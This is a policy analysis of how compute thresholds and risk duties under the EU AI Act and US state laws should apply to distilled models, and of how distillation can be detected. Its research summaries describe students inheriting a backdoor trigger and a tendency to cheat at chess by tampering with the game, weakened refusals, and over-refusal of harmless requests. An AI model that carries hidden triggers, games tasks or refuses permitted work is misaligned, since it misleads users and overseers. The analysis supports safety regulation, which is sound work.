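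The change could be severe for a research group. s1 was fine-tuned from weights that took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If training its Gemini teacher took more than 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, full inheritance would put s1 above the EU threshold. Anyone who repeated its seven GPU hours of fine-tuning and placed the model on the EU market could then become a provider of a model presumed to pose systemic risk.

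## Should a student be exempt when its teacher is already regulated?

Full inheritance can make a student's provider repeat work that the teacher's provider has already done. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), companies that sign should complete a full risk assessment of a model with systemic risk at least before it goes on the market. A developer with one large teacher and five small students could therefore face six assessments, even though all five students learned from the same assessed teacher. Exempting students of regulated teachers would remove this repetition.

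The exemption makes sense only if an assessment of the teacher also describes the student. An assessment of dangerous capabilities roughly applies to both, since a student is usually weaker than its teacher, but an assessment of refusals and other safety behaviour often doesn't. Sometimes nobody has assessed the teacher at all.

### Four cases

| Case | Example | What the student's provider can see |
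|---|---|---|
| Same provider | Meta distils Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark | All of its own test results |
| Different provider, paid service | A startup trains on a closed chatbot's answers | Published summaries at most |
| Different provider, open-weight teacher | Bespoke-32B learns from DeepSeek-R1 | Published documents and the teacher's weights |
| Teacher regulated only abroad, or nowhere | A company sells a student in the EU but keeps its teacher out | Foreign documents, or nothing |

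The argument for exemption is strongest when one company makes both teacher and student, because that company has the teacher, its test results and the people who ran the tests. The European Commission already accepts that such a provider may develop some safety measures once and apply them to all its models.

When the teacher is a paid service, another company holds the assessment. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories publish high-level summaries when needed to reduce risks. A startup can't tell from a summary whether the teacher's tests suit its student, and the teacher's provider has little reason to help a competitor. If the teacher is open-weight, the startup can at least run its own tests on it.

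The argument for exempting the student fails if nobody has assessed the teacher, because there is no work to repeat. The AI Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, but a teacher that stays outside that market may escape it. Under a Commission rule for a similar situation, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product sold there, the second company counts as the model's provider. By the same reasoning, the student's provider should take on the duties when the teacher's provider has none.

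### Does safety training survive distillation?

Even copying a teacher's refusals can make a student less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the researchers sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini. They fine-tuned three open-weight models on its replies, then tested them on 3,150 other prompts. This closely matches the paid-service case, because they had only the teacher's text. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts, a lower rate than any student's before training, yet all three students gave unsafe answers more often after training.

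Harmless training data can have the same effect. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small models from larger ones in the same families, using 15,000 ordinary instructions. All the teachers and students had already had safety training. The table shows how often each student complied with harmful requests. The two experiments used different tests, so their rates are not comparable.

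| Student | Teacher | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | o1-mini | Replies to harmful prompts | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | o1-mini | Replies to harmful prompts | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | o1-mini | Replies to harmful prompts | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary instructions | 12.2% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Ordinary instructions | 11.6% | 19.6% |
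| Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary instructions | 17.7% | 30.8% |

The first row may be noise, since repeated runs showed no statistically significant change for Llama 3 8B. Gemma's decline persisted across runs, averaging 19.7%.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues trace part of the damage to the way o1-mini refuses. An automated judge classed about a third of o1-mini's replies as "boundary" examples, such as careful discussions of a sensitive subject that are only just safe. A small model may learn to discuss the subject without learning where to stop. Removing those replies reduced or reversed the damage, though the students still lost some arithmetic ability.

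In the other experiment, the results depended heavily on formatting. The table shows results from training data that included the special markers separating a user's turn from the model's. Without these markers, the Qwen student stayed at 17.8%, while the Llama student still rose to 29.8%. The teachers were the same either way, so nobody could have predicted the difference by assessing them. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same instructions, the Qwen student reached 31.9%, slightly worse than after distillation, which suggests that further training of any kind causes some of the harm.

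DeepSeek-R1's students give a more mixed result. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared all six with instruction-tuned models of the same families and sizes, using Chinese safety questions. On multiple-choice questions about spotting risky content, four students did worse. The 14-billion-parameter student fell the most, from 91.6% to 81.9%, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama student improved from 69.2% to 76.5%. On open questions that a model should refuse, four of the six gave harmful answers less often than their counterparts. The other two, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, went from no harmful answers to about 1%.

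The same team then fine-tuned the whole R1 family on about 50,000 safety and reasoning examples. The models' average accuracy at spotting risky content rose by 10.7 percentage points, with no marked loss of reasoning ability. A student's provider can therefore repair much of the damage, but has to test the student to find it.

Other 2026 experiments also found both gains and losses. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), students of a reasoning model leaked private information in 50% of one set of attacks, compared with 97% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. But the students refused 32% of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary models. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that training R1's 7-billion-parameter student on another model's outputs improved its safety by 25.3% but weakened its reasoning.

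A student can also behave better than its teacher. The teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused nearly every harmless request because its developers had steered it towards refusal. Its students learned the safety behaviour without refusing harmless requests. A regulator who relied on the teacher's tests would have wrongly expected the students to refuse them too.

The best evidence for exemption concerns abilities that a developer has removed. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained small models on two kinds of material, such as English and Korean, then suppressed what the models had learned from one of them. A little fine-tuning usually brings a suppressed ability back. When they distilled the suppressed model into a student with random starting weights, the student relearned the ability much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that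 had never seen the material.

This protection depends on what the student knew before distillation. In another experiment, the original model, which knew both kinds of material, learned to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted kind. The two gave almost the same answers, but the original model relearned the unwanted material quickly. A startup that trains an existing open-weight model on a chatbot's answers is in much the same position. The chatbot's provider may have removed knowledge of dangerous biology, but the startup's base model may still have it.

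### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some traits pass from teacher to student through seemingly unrelated data, an effect Cloud and colleagues named in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a model to prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy came to prefer owls too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues point out in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has a different base.

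*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises how a student can pick up traits from its teacher beyond those it was meant to learn. If the two models began with the same weights, a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's.

Weakened refusals can spread in a similar way to a harmless owl preference. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed two models' refusals to varying degrees and collected their answers to 1,000 harmless prompts. They trained a fresh copy of each model on its answers, then tested the copies on 100 harmful prompts.

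| Model | Teacher complied | Its student complied | Student of the unaltered teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 60% | 6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 97% | 33% | 2% |

These are the most heavily altered teachers. With a milder change, the Llama teacher complied with 45% of harmful prompts and its student with only 5%, so a student does not always inherit a serious flaw. The Qwen students got steadily worse as their teachers did.

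Dubiński and colleagues extended the method to more complex behaviour. They steered a model to cheat at chess by tampering with the game, then trained a student to match its probabilities on number sequences. The student tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Another teacher had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, and answered in French whenever a prompt mentioned a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's, though the student's training data contained neither names nor French.

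Later work has weakened the shared-base condition without overturning it:

- Tang and colleagues used small open models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control had. Between different architectures, 14% did. The median gain among those students was 35 percentage points in the same-model runs and 2.5 between architectures.
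- In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher's numbers led a Qwen student to name cats as its favourite animal in 57–80% of answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none.
- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo.

Most of these tests used number sequences. Ordinary text seems to carry traits between model families more easily, according to earlier work reviewed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*.

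Hidden traits are therefore most worrying when a developer distils a model into a copy or close relative, especially with access to the teacher's probabilities. This is more likely when one company makes both models or when the teacher is open-weight. A startup that buys text from a closed chatbot and trains an unrelated model is less exposed to hidden traits, though it still has the problem of lost refusals.

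A good assessment of the teacher might reveal a flaw to look for in the student. But Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's, so a test for the teacher's exact flaw could miss a related flaw in the student.

### Limits a legislature could borrow

Five existing or proposed rules could keep full inheritance from burdening every student. Only the $5 million floor was written for distillation.

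| Limit | Cases it resolves | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for free resources | Open-weight teachers, plus a provider's own older open releases | Nobody may have tested the open teacher |
| One-third rule | Another company's open-weight teacher, if the student reuses its weights | A tiny training run can undo refusals |
| Right to contest classification | Weak students in all four cases | Strong students still repeat the teacher's assessment |
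| $5 million floor | Cheap students in all four cases | Some cheap students are very capable |
| $500 million revenue test | Small companies, whoever made the teacher | Revenue is unrelated to the student's risk |

Casper and colleagues would exempt free, open resources partly because records of how developers made them are often inconsistent. Bespoke-32B would therefore not inherit R1's compute. A startup that paid for a chatbot's answers would inherit the chatbot's compute, because the exemption would not cover purchases.

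The exception for a developer's own open releases lasts about six months. If Meta released an open teacher and started on a student three months later, the teacher's compute would count toward the student's, but it would not if Meta started eight months later. The compute of a closed teacher, such as Muse Spark, counts however old the model is.

However, the fact that a model is free to download doesn't show that it is safe. Zhang, Lei and colleagues cite a test by a Cisco subsidiary and the University of Pennsylvania in which all 50 harmful prompts succeeded against R1. An exemption for free resources would still apply to R1's students.

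According to the European Commission, EU law exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, and those based outside the EU need not appoint a representative there, but only if the model poses no systemic risk. An open-weight student that inherited more than 10^25 FLOP would lose both exemptions, and a university group outside the EU could easily spend longer on compliance than on training the model.

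When an outside company modifies a model, the Commission normally treats that company as the new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large change affects systemic risk. This one-third rule doesn't cover a company's changes to its own model, and it doesn't clearly cover a student with fresh weights.

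Suppose a legislature extended the Commission's one-third limit for modifications to distillation and used the teacher's compute as the baseline. For the 405-billion-parameter teacher, a third is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer of the 8-billion-parameter student could train on 14.7 trillion tokens, with the teacher's probabilities at every position, before reaching that limit. That is nearly as many as the 15.6 trillion tokens the teacher was trained on. The Commission chose a relative limit because a given modification takes more compute on a larger model, but that reasoning does not hold when the limit is based on one model's compute and the training is done on another.

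If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, and the original poses systemic risk, the rule sets the limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. If the same limit applied to distillation, it would exempt phi-4, whose own run and synthetic data took roughly 10^24 FLOP, without anyone having to guess GPT-4o's total.

Compute is a poor measure of changes in safety. If the 15,000 instructions that Budathoki and colleagues used averaged 300 tokens, ten passes would take about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP for the Llama student and its teacher together. That would be less than 1/300,000 of the compute used to produce the student's starting weights, yet the student's compliance with harmful requests more than tripled.

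A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model still does not pose systemic risk. It must make this argument when it notifies the European Commission, within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or the provider learning that it will. The provider bears the burden of proof, and can use benchmark scores, forecasts and details of the training as evidence.

This works well for weak students, because the test is whether a model matches the most advanced models, and a 100-million-parameter student plainly doesn't. But the Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. Under additive inheritance, that student's total could be nearly four times the threshold, and the provider would have to explain why the total indicates so little about the model's capabilities.

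The procedure works less well for a capable student. The Commission won't accept safety measures as grounds for removing the classification, so it doesn't help if the student reliably refuses harmful requests. A clean assessment of the teacher wouldn't help either, since it doesn't make the student less capable. The duties also continue while the Commission considers the argument.

The AI Act also describes successful challenges as exceptional, and the European Commission expects the code's safety chapter to concern only a small number of providers. But successful challenges would become routine if 60 startups each distilled a modest student from a frontier chatbot.

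New York's original RAISE Act covered a distilled model only if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. This threshold is a simple and predictable way to spare small projects. At $3 per GPU hour, fine-tuning s1 cost about $21 in compute. Distilling R1's 32-billion-parameter student, one of the strongest in the family, cost perhaps $5,000, excluding the cost of its starting weights.

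The floor would exempt both students, whether or not anyone had assessed their teachers. This exemption is hardest to defend when the teacher is unregulated, because then nobody has tested either model. A provider with a large, expensive student would get no relief, even if it had just finished a thorough assessment of the teacher.

New York and California now reserve their heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, smaller developers of frontier models must still publish a transparency report when they deploy one and report critical safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. They do not have to publish a safety framework or send summaries of catastrophic risk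 from internal use to the state.

If either state adopted full inheritance, this test would spare a startup most of the compliance work while keeping its student on record. It would not reduce the work for Meta or Google, which could have many similar students to report on. Even a retailer that has little to do with frontier AI would become a large frontier developer if it had $1 billion in sales and distilled a general-purpose assistant from a chatbot above 10^26 FLOP. New York exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research, but Cooley finds no comparable exemption in California.

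### Reusing the teacher's assessment

The student's provider could instead reuse the parts of the teacher's assessment that still apply and test only what changed. The EU's code (Samwald et al.) already lets providers do a full assessment without repeating parts of a model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate. This provision concerns one model over time, so applying it to a student with fresh weights would need either a broad reading or an explicit rule.

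Applied to distillation, the division might look like this:

| Part of the assessment | Reuse for the student? |
|---|---|
| List of risks and how they might unfold | Mostly |
| Literature, market research and forecasts | Yes, if recent |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | As a rough ceiling, with a shorter set of tests to confirm it |
| Tests of refusals and other behaviour | No |
| Known flaws and backdoors | Yes, as a list of things to test for |
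| Safeguards and protection against theft | Only where both models run on the same systems |
| Monitoring after release | No |

A student trained with further reinforcement learning, or by more than one strong teacher, would need fuller capability tests, because it may have skills that no single teacher's assessment covers.

The extra testing, which a full exemption would make optional, need not take much compute. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used 3,150 prompts to find that Gemma's rate of unsafe answers had quadrupled. If an 8-billion-parameter student wrote 500 tokens in reply to each, the replies would take about 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP, or roughly a minute of one GPU's time at the speed Meta reported for Behemoth's training. Real systems generate text less efficiently, and someone has to grade the answers, but a small research group could manage it.

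Outside evaluators cost more, but the code lets a signatory skip them if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki. A provider could show this most easily for a student of its own teacher, since it has the records for both. But given the evidence on refusals, it should have to compare the two models' behaviour, not just point to their common origin.

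Cheap tests will miss some flaws. A standard set of harmful prompts, for example, would be unlikely to reveal that a model switches to French when a woman's name is mentioned. The teacher's provider might know about such a trigger, so the student's provider needs the list of known flaws more than the rest of the file. Sharing that list is easy within one company. When the teacher belongs to another company, a legislature would have to require the teacher's provider to share the list, or let the AI Office pass on the relevant parts. The code encourages cooperation with companies that license or modify a model, but it is unclear whether a startup that only buys answers from a chatbot does either.

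For a teacher regulated only abroad, the student's provider could start with the foreign documents. A large developer's transparency report in California or New York summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk. Cooley explains that this covers certain kinds of AI conduct that could kill or badly injure over 50 people or cause damage above $1 billion. The EU's definition of systemic risk also includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so the provider would have to assess those risks itself. If no country regulates the teacher and its developer has published nothing, the student's provider has to do the whole assessment.

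## Can anyone establish which teacher was used and what it cost to train?

An honest developer can usually name the models it deliberately learned from, but if it bought answers from a closed chatbot, it won't know how much compute trained that chatbot. A dishonest developer can hide that it used a teacher. Current tests are good at picking the right teacher from a shortlist, but much less reliable at deciding whether there was a teacher at all.

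### The compute behind a closed teacher

Only the provider of a teacher model has the parameter and token counts, or the hardware records, needed to calculate the model's training compute. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend using hardware records for regulation, but acknowledge that this doesn't work for closed models that a developer accesses through another company's service.

The student's developer can't calculate exactly even the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, because that depends on the teacher's parameter count, but it can estimate a rough upper limit from its bill. At $3 per GPU hour and the speed Meta reported for Behemoth's training, a dollar pays for about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Unless the chatbot's provider sells at a loss, $10,000 worth of answers probably took no more than about 5 × 10^21 FLOP to generate. The developer can't use the bill to set a similar limit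 on the compute used to train the teacher.

Companies that modify someone else's model have the same problem. Microsoft's German subsidiary raised it in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, which it sent to Germany's economy ministry on 23 June 2025. (The German parliament's lobby register lists the sender and date in *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026).) Under the draft EU code at the time, providers would disclose training compute to the authorities but not to companies building on their models.

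Casper and colleagues would accept a documented estimate of the teacher's training compute when a developer queries a closed outside model. They compare this to financial accounting, where companies report an estimated "fair value" for some assets. Regulators could publish approved estimation methods and say how much error they will tolerate.

### When an estimate is good enough

The European Commission's guidelines allow a 30% margin of error in estimates of training compute. A developer with its own records can realistically meet that, but outsiders' estimates are much less accurate. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores, for example, were sometimes off by a factor of 5.

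Suppose an estimate of the teacher's compute could be ten times too high or too low, and the student's own compute is small enough to ignore:

| Estimate for the teacher (FLOP) | Possible range | Student above 10^23? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^24 | Unclear | No | No |
| 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^23 to 4 × 10^25 | Yes | Unclear | No |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^24 to 3.8 × 10^26 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
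| 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^27 | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The estimate is conclusive only when it is more than ten times above or below the threshold. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, any estimate between 10^24 and 10^26 is inconclusive. A 30% margin of error would narrow that range to between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25.

Most of the teachers a regulator cares about are in the wider range. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI lists at or above 10^25 FLOP, only two are above 10^26. An outsider whose estimate could be off by a factor of ten couldn't confidently place the other 31 above or below the EU threshold.

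A legislature would have to decide how to treat these unclear cases. It could borrow the AI Office's draft condition for modified models and count the teacher's compute only if the developer could reasonably be expected to know it. That would spare startups from guessing, but it would exempt many models distilled from closed chatbots.

### Why status inheritance needs less information

Under status inheritance, the student's developer needs to know only whether the teacher is above the threshold, which the teacher's provider has to work out anyway. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The developer could check that list for the teacher without learning the confidential compute figure.

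Additive inheritance could work in a similar way. The startup would name its teacher, and the AI Office would add the compute figure in private. But the startup would not know its duties until the AI Office replied, and the AI Office may have no figure for a teacher that its provider keeps out of the EU. In that case, status inheritance would also need an outside estimate, which would not settle the status of a teacher in the unclear range.

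The difference between additive and status inheritance is largest when many models generated a dataset. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a collection of preference data whose creators used 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. Under additive inheritance, a developer who trained on it might need a compute figure for every model. Under status inheritance, one teacher known to be above the threshold would be enough to put the student above it, but showing that the student is below it would still require knowing the status of all 17.

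### Teachers that nobody recorded

Sometimes even an honest developer doesn't know which models were the teachers. DeepSeek noticed answers from OpenAI's models in the web pages used to train V3-Base, but a page like this doesn't show which model generated the answers. This matters because the training compute of an early ChatGPT model and that of GPT-4 could easily fall on opposite sides of 10^25 FLOP.

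Because the Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data, developers do not have to trace where such text came from, but a full-inheritance rule that covered it would require them to. Datasets that developers have merged, filtered and rewritten are even harder to trace if nobody recorded the source of each example, and developers would then have nothing to enter in a lineage record.

Developers may also have a reason not to keep such records. The terms of service for Claude and GPT generally forbid customers from using the models to build competing language models, although Interconnects describes this term as largely unenforced. A startup that named its teacher in a report to a regulator might be admitting a breach of contract. Lee explains in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legal risk depends on how the developer accessed the teacher and under what limits. A disclosure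 rule would probably work better if the regulator kept the teachers' names confidential, at least from the teachers' providers.

### Distillation without permission

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of distilling its Claude models without permission. It alleged that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with the models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). OpenAI made a similar allegation that month in a letter to a congressional committee, quoted in Defense One (2026).

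The US government took up the issue in April. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a White House memorandum and a House bill that would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies in a joint cybersecurity advisory. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a common, neutral technique, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

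Anthropic based its attribution on its own records, such as IP addresses and request metadata, and sometimes on corroboration from industry partners. It didn't rely on tests of the finished student models. Anthropic's records can show who collected the answers, but usually not which model the buyer trained on them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders can't check its logs.

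The agencies' advisory would be a poor basis for calculating inherited compute. It dates one company's distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025 but lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, among the teachers. It also calls that company's published training cost misleading because the figure leaves out distilled data, but it doesn't give a corrected one.

Public documents sometimes show which teacher was used, even when no logs are available. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other records and found evidence that Chinese organisations were training models on the output of American ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

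### What a developer who denies distilling could be made to prove

No developer can prove that its training data contains no text from a given model, so it is more reasonable for a regulator to ask the developer to show where its post-training data came from. The models distilled from R1 were trained on 800,000 examples and s1 on 1,000, and data on that scale is much easier to document than trillions of tokens of web text. The regulator could also ask for bills from AI providers and a copy of the model from before post-training.

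The Commission already has the power to request documents, but Erben and colleagues warn that comparing a provider's documents with one another can't reliably expose fraud. They recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and further investigation of models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. An undeclared teacher could produce that pattern, but so could better data or algorithms.

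The copy from before post-training would be useful because the most thorough detection study depends on one. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, collected answers from several candidate teachers and measured how well the student and an earlier checkpoint predicted them:

score = earlier checkpoint's loss − student's loss

A high score means the student has become better at predicting that teacher's answers. The candidate with the highest score is the likely teacher. With four candidates, this method identified the teacher almost perfectly for 19 students the researchers had distilled themselves. With ten candidates, it was right for all six of R1's students and for a later version of s1 trained on R1's reasoning. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify each of three teachers.

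Choosing the highest-scoring candidate assumes that the real teacher is on the list. To decide whether any candidate taught the student, the researchers required the top score to lead the second by a minimum amount. The right minimum depended heavily on the teacher. A minimum set using students of the same teachers gave the right answer in 82.9% of cases, but accuracy fell to 60.5% with an unfamiliar teacher. A stricter test, which also required two sets of prompts to yield the same teacher, still produced five false positives in 19 cases with an unfamiliar teacher. It missed six of the 19 real students either way, all of them students of a Llama model that doesn't write out its reasoning.

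Those error rates would be a serious problem if distillation were rare. If a regulator tested 100 models, 10 of which had learned from an unfamiliar teacher, it would catch about 7 of the 10 and falsely accuse about 24 of the other 90.

The method also failed completely on R1's students when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning. Developers of closed reasoning models often hide or summarise the reasoning, so the test may be weakest for the teachers whose compute is hardest to find out. A dishonest developer could also hide much of the change by handing over an "earlier" checkpoint that had already learned from the teacher.

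Other methods have had lower error rates in narrower experiments:

- **Pooling evidence.** *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) reports a test that combined evidence from many answers and perfectly separated 50 distilled models from 50 independent ones. All had the same small base model, and the auditor had to train comparison models.
- **Watermarks.** A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), students picked it up from their teachers, and a detector flagged 79–81% of their texts, compared with 1.3–1.4% for students of unmarked teachers. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports that another watermark test's rate of false accusations closely matched the rate its designers had chosen.

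Watermarks seem the better basis for a penalty because a regulator can set the risk of a false accusation in advance. But *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) points out that the teacher's provider must add them before anyone collects the text. Watermarks therefore can't show whether a suspected student learned from a teacher's unmarked answers.

None of these methods measures the teacher's compute. Rawat and colleagues tested only cases in which a single teacher supplied the last stage of training, and they treat their findings about models with disputed origins as preliminary. For now, a positive result is a good reason to request a developer's records, but it does not prove distillation by itself.

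### The industry objection to tracking

In its submission to the German economy ministry, Microsoft asked regulators to drop the requirement to track compute used for synthetic data. It argued that the final training mixture rarely includes a whole synthetic dataset, and that isolating the compute used to generate the included portions is "technically infeasible".

Erben and colleagues share some of this concern. A developer might generate 10 or 100 answers for each one it keeps, so the finished dataset doesn't show how much compute each example took.

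A developer that generated the text itself can log every token the teacher processed and count the compute for the whole generation job, as the Commission's final guidelines require, instead of working backwards from the finished dataset. If the teacher is closed, Casper and colleagues would let the developer give an estimate and explain the reasoning in an itemised report. Epoch AI made a rough estimate for Microsoft's phi-4 from outside the company.

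Microsoft has a stronger point about datasets that serve several models. If a developer uses a tenth of a dataset for one model, counting the whole generation job overstates the compute that went into that model. Splitting the job's compute by the share of tokens used would be a reasonable approximation, though it wouldn't account for differences in how many answers the developer discarded.

The objection matters less for the teacher's training compute, which doesn't depend on how much text the student learned from. The developer only has to know which teachers contributed. If the law exempted teachers that supplied less than 1% of training tokens, the developer would also have to track how much of each teacher's text reached the final mixture. That is easy if it labelled each file when the text was generated, but may be impossible otherwise.
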